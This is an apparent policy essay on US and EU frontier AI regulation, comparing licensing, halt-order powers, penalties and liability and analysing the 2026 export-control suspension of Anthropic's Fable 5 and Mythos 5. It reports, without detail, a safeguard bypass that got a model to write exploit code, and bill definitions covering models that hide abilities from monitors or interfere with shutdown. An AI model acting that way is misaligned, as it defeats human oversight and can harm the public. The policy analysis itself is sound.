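The FRONTIER Act reserves its criminal penalties for violations of halt orders. Anyone who wilfully violates one, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay up to $1 million per violation. For ordinary duties, the bill requires signatures from a developer's lead auditor and the head of its IVO assessment, but not from the developer's own executives. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency, but requiring the chief executive's signature would make it harder for them to claim later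 that they didn't know what the company had reported.

### Whether anyone has paid yet

No developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under any of the frontier AI laws in the table. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and neither House bill has become law. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and no such fine had become public by early October.

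SB 53 has been in force for longer. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plan and mainly requires them to follow it honestly. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no penalty has been made public.

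California sued OpenAI in November under older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Besides civil penalties, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a judge counts violations narrowly, complying with those orders would probably cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

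## Deciding whether to require a licence, and when to revoke it

A rich developer can pay almost any fine and carry on, but a developer that loses a legally required licence has to stop. Before Congress can use the threat of revocation, it has to decide exactly what the licence permits.

### Company or model, training or release

Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government could license either the company or the activity, and could require a licence only for release or for training too. A company licence resembles a bank charter. The supervisor checks the developer's security, staff and procedures, then lets it operate under set conditions until the licence is due for renewal. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework mostly took this form, and so does Representative Jayapal's proposed charter. With a company licence, the supervisor doesn't have to review every update, but a careful company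 can still train a dangerous model. Licensing each model deals with that risk but requires the supervisor to make many more decisions.

| Licence | Possible threshold | Evidence | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Spending or compute | Security, staff and risk procedures | All covered work stops |
| Training run | Planned compute | Security and a risk assessment for that run | That run stops |
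| Release of a model | Test results | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | That model comes off the market |

A training licence has to depend on something the developer knows in advance, since nobody can test a model before it exists, but a release licence can depend on what the finished model can do. The second approach is closer to what Altman wanted in 2023.

Congress could also base the threshold on company size. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. A licensing law could use the same test, though the framework doesn't propose a licence. The test would exempt start-ups, including any that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

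*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (Common Dreams, October 2026) would require any frontier developer to hold a federal licence before listing on the stock market. That would give Congress leverage just as Anthropic wants to raise money. But selling shares does not make a developer's models more dangerous, and the essay has to extend the requirement separately to companies already listed, such as Alphabet.

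### Evidence, duration and two analogies

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development licence require a company to show it can protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. They also thought it might be sensible to require tests partway through training, because dangerous abilities can appear before a run ends. A licence could make the rest of the run depend on the results.

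For release, the paper sorts models into four levels of assessed risk. A supervisor could turn these into four kinds of decision:

- If severe risks are very unlikely, the developer can release the model without special conditions.
- If tests find no severe risk but leave serious doubt, the developer can release the model under close monitoring for perhaps 12 months.
- If the model has some severe risks and some safe uses, the developer must check customers' identities and block certain uses.
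- If the developer can't reduce a severe risk enough, it must keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

The paper's two precedents for licensing development show what the conditions might look like. An experimental aircraft in the United States can't carry paying passengers, and it has to stay in an assigned area until its operator has shown that it is controllable. A regulator could similarly require a developer to run a new model only on isolated computers until certain tests were finished. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory's registration to hold dangerous pathogens lasts at most three years, and the people who handle them must pass a security check. That program uses a list of organisms already known to be dangerous. Nobody can list the dangerous models before companies train them, so a licensing requirement for development would have to cover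 some harmless models too.

To keep such requirements from shutting out smaller organisations, Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies.

### Grounds and procedure for revocation

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule allows the agency to revoke a licence if the holder violates the governing statute or the agency's rules and orders, or if the agency discovers conditions that would have justified refusing the original application. An AI supervisor would need a power similar to the second, because users often find abilities in a model that the developer's tests missed, and the developer might have done nothing wrong.

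Section 558 of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets the default procedure for withdrawing or suspending a licence. Before starting proceedings, an agency must tell the licence holder in writing which facts may justify the action, then give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. If an inspector found that a developer had stored a model's weights on a poorly protected server, the supervisor would have to describe the problem in writing and let the developer fix it. If the developer did so, the supervisor normally could not revoke the licence. The section sets no time limit for the correction, so an AI statute should set one.

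An agency can skip this warning if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Under section 558, a developer that knowingly faked its test results would have no right to a warning first. A supervisor could also suspend a model immediately if criminals were using it to attack hospitals. The developer could still contest the decision afterwards.

Section 558 also affects how long a licence should last. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency decides. If release licences lasted one year, a staff shortage at the supervisor would therefore not force a model off the market, but a developer whose renewal was in doubt could also keep selling while it waited. An agency can't avoid the section by calling a licence a registration, certificate or charter, because the Act counts those as licences,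 but Congress can write an exemption.

### Customers and existing copies

When the government suspends a laboratory's registration for dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must stop using them, secure them and follow instructions about what to do with them. An order revoking a model's licence should be just as specific, because the weights still exist afterwards and the developer may want to keep using the model internally.

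A suspension in June 2026 gave some idea of the effect on customers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to comply, and objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

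Customers lost access to the newest models for 19 days but could still use an older one. If the government had suspended the whole company, they would have lost the older model too. This is a good reason to license models separately and to require each developer to keep an older approved model ready as a replacement.

Suspension works much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. The supervisor could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not delete those on other people's computers. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing regime partly to prevent developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and ability. Because an open release is practically irreversible, the supervisor should demand stronger evidence before allowing one.

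### Whether a large developer would believe the threat

A developer may doubt that anyone would close it down if banks, hospitals and government departments rely on it. Anderljung and colleagues cite the power of EU supervisors to revoke a bank's licence. The European Central Bank has used this power, but against small banks such as Malta's Pilatus Bank in 2018.

Large banks have fared better. In 2012 HSBC admitted that weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. It paid $1.9 billion and kept its US charter. A 2016 House committee staff report concluded that Justice Department leaders had overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared the effect on the financial system. A money-laundering conviction could have put the charter at risk.

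Closing an AI developer might be even harder on its customers than closing a bank. When a US bank fails, the government usually moves its insured deposits to another bank within days. A hospital that has built software around one model would have to test a replacement before switching.

Bank regulators use sanctions that fall between a fine and closure. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted until 2025. An AI supervisor could likewise limit how much compute a developer used for new training runs, or stop it from taking new customers, until it had fixed a problem. Such a limit would hurt the developer a lot in a fast-moving market but would not disrupt service to existing customers, so the supervisor would be more likely to impose it than to revoke a licence.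 The June suspension shows that the US government is willing to switch off a leading model despite its popularity, at least briefly.

### Protecting incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and used occupational licensing as an example. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, suspects Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking it for that reason. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to slow down if their models frightened them and to stop pretending they needed a regulatory approval process to do it. A licence requirement could help an established company, which could keep selling its approved models while a challenger waited for permission.

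But Sacks also described the two companies as a duopoly, and they reached that position without a licensing law. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued that the enormous fixed cost of training pushes the market towards a few companies anyway. West (2026) cited their work in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, arguing that existing laws and policies had helped concentrate control of the industry. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Korinek co-wrote, proposed considering licences but warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

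The stronger reply to Sacks is to require licences only above a high threshold. The FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers start at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, and the cost of an application would be minor for a company that size. Delay would hurt it more, so the supervisor should have to meet deadlines and should test an incumbent's new model as strictly as a challenger's. A columnist in Fortune (2026) gave a weaker reply, that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. This comparison proves little because restaurants are cheap to open.

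### Early rules and slower research

Legal scholars disagree about whether licensing should wait for better standards. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), want the law to presume that high-risk AI is unlawful until its developer justifies it. Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), question whether licensing is technically and institutionally feasible. *What Should Be Done* warned in June 2026 that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. Congress could reduce this problem by leaving the tests out of the statute and letting the supervisor revise them when each licence is renewed, although this would make planning harder for developers.

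There is some evidence that requiring approval slows innovation. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after Congress required proof that drugs worked. Drug innovation also declined in Britain, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. For AI, *What Should Be Done* argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, and that they need large-scale public use to learn which safeguards work.

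Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By that estimate, a 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can train its next model while the supervisor reviews the last one. Letting a limited group of customers use the model during the review would reduce the loss further and give developers some of the experience they need.

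### Executive Order 14409 and the permission that followed

Competition with China was also a major concern for the White House. The Next Web reports that on 21 May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". It says the draft required a 90-day review before release. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the draft nearly identical to the final order, so it is unclear how much Trump removed.

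The US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days of early access and help choose the partners that get the model next. All of this is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

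That disclaimer left the government's other powers intact. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. He said publicly, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). The model became public on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process.

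Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the White House's approach "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Developers had to get permission without the protections that a licensing law normally provides. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Section 558 normally requires written notice of the facts, but the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from that section. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models, according to Forlini (2026).

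### Licensing the verifiers instead

The FRONTIER Act would license the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that the largest developers would have to hire, but not the developers themselves.

One advantage of this arrangement is that developers would not have to wait for the government before releasing a model, and officials would not have to define a safe model before allowing one. A President would also have fewer chances to trade permission for favours. That worry is reasonable, since the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The threat of revocation is also more believable because the public doesn't depend on any particular IVO, although a developer might if there were only one or two.

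The main loss is that the developer no longer has to prove anything to the government before release. Suppose an IVO concludes that a developer's precautions are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent. With a release licence, the supervisor could refuse permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model anyway. The Commerce Secretary could block it only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Revoking a careless IVO's licence would not take the model off the market, and smaller developers would not need an IVO.

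Anthropic's draft bill would require less. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senate negotiators have moved part of the way back towards requiring approval, with a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Officials would still have to discover the danger in time to use that power.

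Congress could get much of the benefit of a licence by barring the wide release of a new model until an IVO has sent the supervisor its assessment, whatever it concludes. Officials would then have the evidence before the release. Developers might have to wait for an IVO, so the rule should take effect only once there are enough IVOs to do the work.

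## Writing the power to halt a model

Without a licensing law, a developer can train, use and release a model until somebody orders it to stop. A statute that creates a halt order must specify who can issue it, what they must find first, which activities it covers, how long it lasts, how the developer can contest it and what ends it. The table compares two House bills from July 2026, Anthropic's draft bill as described by Baker Botts, and the EU's AI Act, the only one of the four in force. A dash means no detail is available.

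| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covered incident that has already happened | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | "Necessary and appropriate" |
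| What it can stop | Development, release and internal use | Systems offered to others | Release or use | Availability on the EU market |
| How long it lasts | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable | No limit stated | – | No limit stated |
| Developer's hearing | Decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days | Before the judge | Normally at least 10 working days to respond beforehand |
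| Court review | Of final orders | On a petition within 60 days | Comes first | EU courts |

### The finding

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before halting a model. The U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Before making the finding, Commerce must apply any methods it has published for judging such risks. The Secretary must give the facts and reasons in writing.

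The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. One Secretary might apply the definition to any model that could already help someone make a pathogen, while another might apply it only to an attack in progress. If Congress wants to reserve the power for harm that is close, the definition should refer to when the harm would occur.

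Anthropic's draft has the same casualty and damage figures but requires a near-term risk. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that helped with a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify.

Homeland Security could act under the AI Kill Switch Act only after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. In the U.S. House text, a system that hides an ability from its monitors or interferes with a shutdown instruction also qualifies, even if nobody is hurt. But the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. If a test showed that a model on sale could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Homeland Security would probably have to wait until someone tried it.

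The same definition is very broad in another respect, because it covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. AI agents sometimes do this in trivial ways, so the main limit on the Secretary is the requirement that any action be proportionate to the incident.

The EU's AI Act has the loosest wording. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the Act doesn't require such a finding before the Commission can order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. EU law generally requires proportionality, so a recall over missing paperwork would probably fail in court. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can then make the developer's own commitments binding instead of issuing an order.

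### A judge or an official

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, given its disputes with the Trump administration. A judge the President can't dismiss gives a company real protection against a halt order meant to punish it.

A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. But the government would need its evidence ready, and the judge would have to very quickly assess a technical claim that might involve classified information. Even a day's delay could matter if a model were contributing to an attack in progress.

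Congress could combine the two by letting the supervisor issue an order that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it. The government could then act immediately, but it could not shut down a developer for weeks without a judge's approval.

### Hearing, expiry and lifting the order

The FRONTIER Act's provisional order takes effect as soon as Commerce serves it on the developer. Commerce must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. Commerce must give the developer the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define "adequate".

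The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Commerce can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and Commerce takes the full 30 days to decide, it has five days left to issue the final order. If it misses that deadline, the developer can resume, and Commerce can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. These limits discourage officials from acting on thin evidence, but an understaffed office could let a well-founded order lapse.

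A provisional order is also hard for the developer to challenge, because courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore cost the developer more than six weeks of sales before it reached a judge. When the FDA orders a company to stop distributing a dangerous medical device, it must offer a hearing within 10 days. Congress could set the same deadline here without delaying the first order.

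Each FRONTIER Act order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Commerce must lift the order once those conditions are met, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Final orders last 90 days, and Commerce can renew them any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting an order. If Homeland Security does not answer the developer's petition within five days, the petition counts as refused. The developer can, however, go to a federal appeals court straight away.

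### The export-control order of June 2026

When the government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had none of these laws to follow. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards against hacking, while a small group of security partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before release.

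Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials asked Dario Amodei to withdraw both models voluntarily and that he refused. IAPP quotes a White House official who later described export controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

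At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a particular company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring Fable or Mythos to any foreign person. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models late that night, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

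The stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The letter also cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation applies to a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It adds that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

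It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless thought the legal framework plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technical information.

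No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

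On 26 June Commerce allowed roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

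The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested eight other models, including its older and less capable Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but the company supplied most of it.

### Which safeguards the June order had

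The order was in writing, named the company and the models, and cited a legal authority. Anthropic had some time to deal with the problem beforehand, though probably only a few hours. Legion could also go to court while the order was in force, which it could not normally do during a FRONTIER Act provisional order.

Most other safeguards were missing. Anthropic said it had no written details to answer, and the government did not provide for a prompt hearing where it would have to justify the order. The public learned the letter's full terms only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The government also published no conditions for restoring access. White House officials first told *WIRED* that Anthropic would have to guarantee nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, according to Lau and colleagues. Security experts said this might be impossible.

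Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order.

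The FRONTIER Act would require much of what was missing, but it might not prevent a repeat. Its ban on other federal restrictions applies only if an imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's stated reason was foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the ban does not apply. To close this gap, Congress would have to specify how the new power fits with export controls, for example by requiring an expiry date and a hearing whenever an export order cuts off American users' access to a model.

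### The 737 MAX precedent

The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how much evidence an experienced regulator wanted before it acted. The aircraft's second crash, in Ethiopia, was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the EU's regulator did so on 12 March. That evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding.

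On 13 March the FAA received refined satellite data on the aircraft's flight path, along with evidence from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off. Both showed similarities to the first crash, in Indonesia. The FAA issued an emergency order that day without claiming to know the cause. Its reason was that the similarities justified investigating whether the two accidents shared one. The order banned US airlines from flying the MAX and everyone else from flying it in US airspace, but it allowed special permits for flights without passengers so that airlines could move aircraft for storage or repair.

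Three days was fast for a government agency, though other regulators acted sooner. The more serious delay came after the first crash, when the FAA let the MAX keep flying despite its own estimate that more fatal accidents would follow. The agency needed to act on that forecast, and a rule requiring an accident before a grounding would not have helped, because one had already happened.

Commerce's June order also came three days after the event that led to it, Fable 5's release. But the FAA had 346 deaths and two similar flight paths as evidence, while Commerce had a report of a bypass and no known victims. A halt power is meant to let a regulator act before people die, so the lack of victims doesn't make the June order wrong. But it makes the written reasons more important, because outsiders have no accident to examine.

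The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, 616 days later. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, a halt that long would need a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. The repeated findings would take some staff time, but they would stop a temporary order from continuing simply because nobody wanted to take responsibility for ending it.

Investigators could compare the two crashes because aircraft carry flight recorders and satellites track them. The Kill Switch Act would make a developer preserve a model's weights and operating data after an order. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders does not require this, and Congress should add the requirement.

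### False alarms and late action

A halt is worth its cost if:

*p × H > C*

A halt is justified when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the halt prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the halt to everyone who relies on the model, including the developer. If a three-week shutdown cost $500 million, it would need a better than 50 per cent chance of preventing $1 billion of damage, or a better than 0.5 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion. An order that disabled only one ability and cost $10 million would need just over a 1 per cent chance of preventing $1 billion of damage.

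These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate *p* well for a new model. They still show why a single standard of proof doesn't suit every order. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce restrict particular uses, users or channels, but requires the same finding for a narrow restriction as for a complete shutdown. A lower standard for narrow, short orders would let the supervisor act earlier, and a higher one for broad or repeated orders would reduce the damage from mistakes.

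In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticises the government for lacking proportionate remedies. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to providing them. It directs Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version.

The June case suggests that a narrower order could be useful. The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also rejects more harmless coding requests. Commerce could have ordered the company to block the technique within a few days and to turn off Fable 5's cybersecurity functions until then. Leaving the rest of the model available would still have carried some risk if Amazon's findings were as serious as Sacks believed,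 because someone who can get around one safeguard may get around another.

False alarms could also delay the supervisor in learning about serious problems. Companies test one another's models and report the weaknesses they find. If a report of a minor weakness can lead to a worldwide shutdown, researchers may hesitate to share their findings with the government, and developers may become less willing to give outsiders access to their models.

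Acting too late may be much worse than halting a model by mistake, because a developer can switch the model back on but nobody can recall a released pathogen. This is a strong argument for allowing a first order on limited evidence, but it does little to justify continuing that order without better evidence.

### People who depend on the model

Legion claimed that the June shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. No judge tested the claim, and Anthropic's older models were still available. The order may also have weakened the defences it was meant to protect, since security teams had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt these teams.

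Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to tell users as soon as practicable about an order and how it might affect them. Homeland Security would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules. The FRONTIER Act's halt provisions require notice to Congress within three days but don't require notice to users. They provide a hearing only for the developer, so a hospital or software company that relied on the model would have no right to take part.

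An order should therefore identify essential users and say whether they can keep using the model, perhaps with closer monitoring. Commerce did something like this on 26 June when it restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations. But it chose them case by case, which invites favouritism. It would be fairer to publish criteria, such as whether losing the model would endanger patients or leave a power company unable to respond to an attack.

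### Models that anyone can download

A halt order, like a licence suspension, has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. Representative Ted Lieu said that the Kill Switch Act, as currently written, would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website. He called this a difficult problem because a company can't fix a model once it has released the weights online.

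The FRONTIER Act goes a little further, with orders that also cover modified versions of a halted model and, unless the order says otherwise, new models trained substantially on its outputs. The orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. They would probably not bind someone unconnected to them who has already downloaded the weights and runs the model alone. The supervisor would need separate powers over the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, and even those powers would not cover someone with enough computers of their own.

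Halting a closed model also prevents little if anyone can download another model that gives the same help. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether help that other models already give can count as a catastrophic risk. To count, a model's help with a weapon must not be "publicly available", which might exclude such help. But another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. Lawyers could argue about this for weeks during an emergency. It would be simpler to require the Secretary to explain how much danger the halt would remove.

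### Stopping internal use

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that expressly lets the government stop the development and internal use of an unreleased model. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that companies offer to others and, according to Broadband Breakfast, excludes incidents during structured testing. The EU's power to withdraw or recall a model is written for models on the market, so the Commission would struggle to use it against one used only internally.

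An order against internal use would usually hurt fewer customers than one against a public model, which is a reason to make it easier to issue. It is harder to enforce, because outsiders can't see whether a model is still running. The supervisor would need inspectors inside the company or access to the developer's computing records. The Kill Switch Act usefully requires Homeland Security to check by audit, inspection or similar means after a company confirms that it has obeyed an order.

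A complete ban on internal use could also keep the developer from fixing the problem. Rozenshtein warned in June that controls on Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce write a narrower order that stopped ordinary internal use of a model but allowed named safety staff to study it on isolated computers.

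## Making developers liable when they skip a required assessment

A halt order addresses harm a model may still cause. A developer that skipped a required assessment may also have to pay for what it has already done. It can owe the state a civil penalty even if nobody is hurt, but it owes damages only if the model harms someone who can connect that harm to the developer's conduct.

A penalty case can make it easier for victims to win damages later. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had already proved in court that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court let a shareholder rely on that finding in his own lawsuit. If a supervisor proved in court that a developer had skipped a required assessment, victims might not have to prove it again. They usually would have to if the case settled without an admission, so the supervisor should consider possible victims before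 agreeing to such a settlement.

### Duty, breach, causation and loss

Victims would probably sue for negligence. They would generally have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused them a legally recognised injury (Keith, *Panel*, 2026).

The duty is easiest to establish in a state with a broad rule such as California's, which holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A developer might still argue that it owes no duty to strangers whom criminals attack with its model. That argument is weaker if a statute requires the developer to test for this danger.

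If no statute requires an assessment, the victim must show that a reasonable developer would have done one, and experts may disagree about that. The doctrine of negligence per se avoids this dispute by treating an unexcused violation of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. The statute must aim to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. States apply the doctrine differently. In California, a violation creates a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. In some states, a violation is only evidence of carelessness.

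A victim's claim can fail if the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The owner's claim failed because the pens were meant to prevent disease, not drowning. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. If a developer skipped a test for catastrophic risks and the model caused $40 million of damage, it could similarly argue that the law was never meant to prevent a loss that small. Congress should specify whether victims of smaller losses can rely on the testing duty.

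Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, even when the developer was careless. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. A cyberattack that closed a port could similarly leave thousands of companies with losses and no claim in negligence.

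### The missing test and the hospital

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model can break into computer networks. A developer skips the test and releases the model. Criminals use the model to attack a hospital group, which loses $40 million. The law expressly protects the owners of computer systems, so duty and breach are fairly simple to prove, and the hospital group has bills to prove its loss. Causation is much harder to prove, because the hospital group has to show what would have happened if the developer had run the test.

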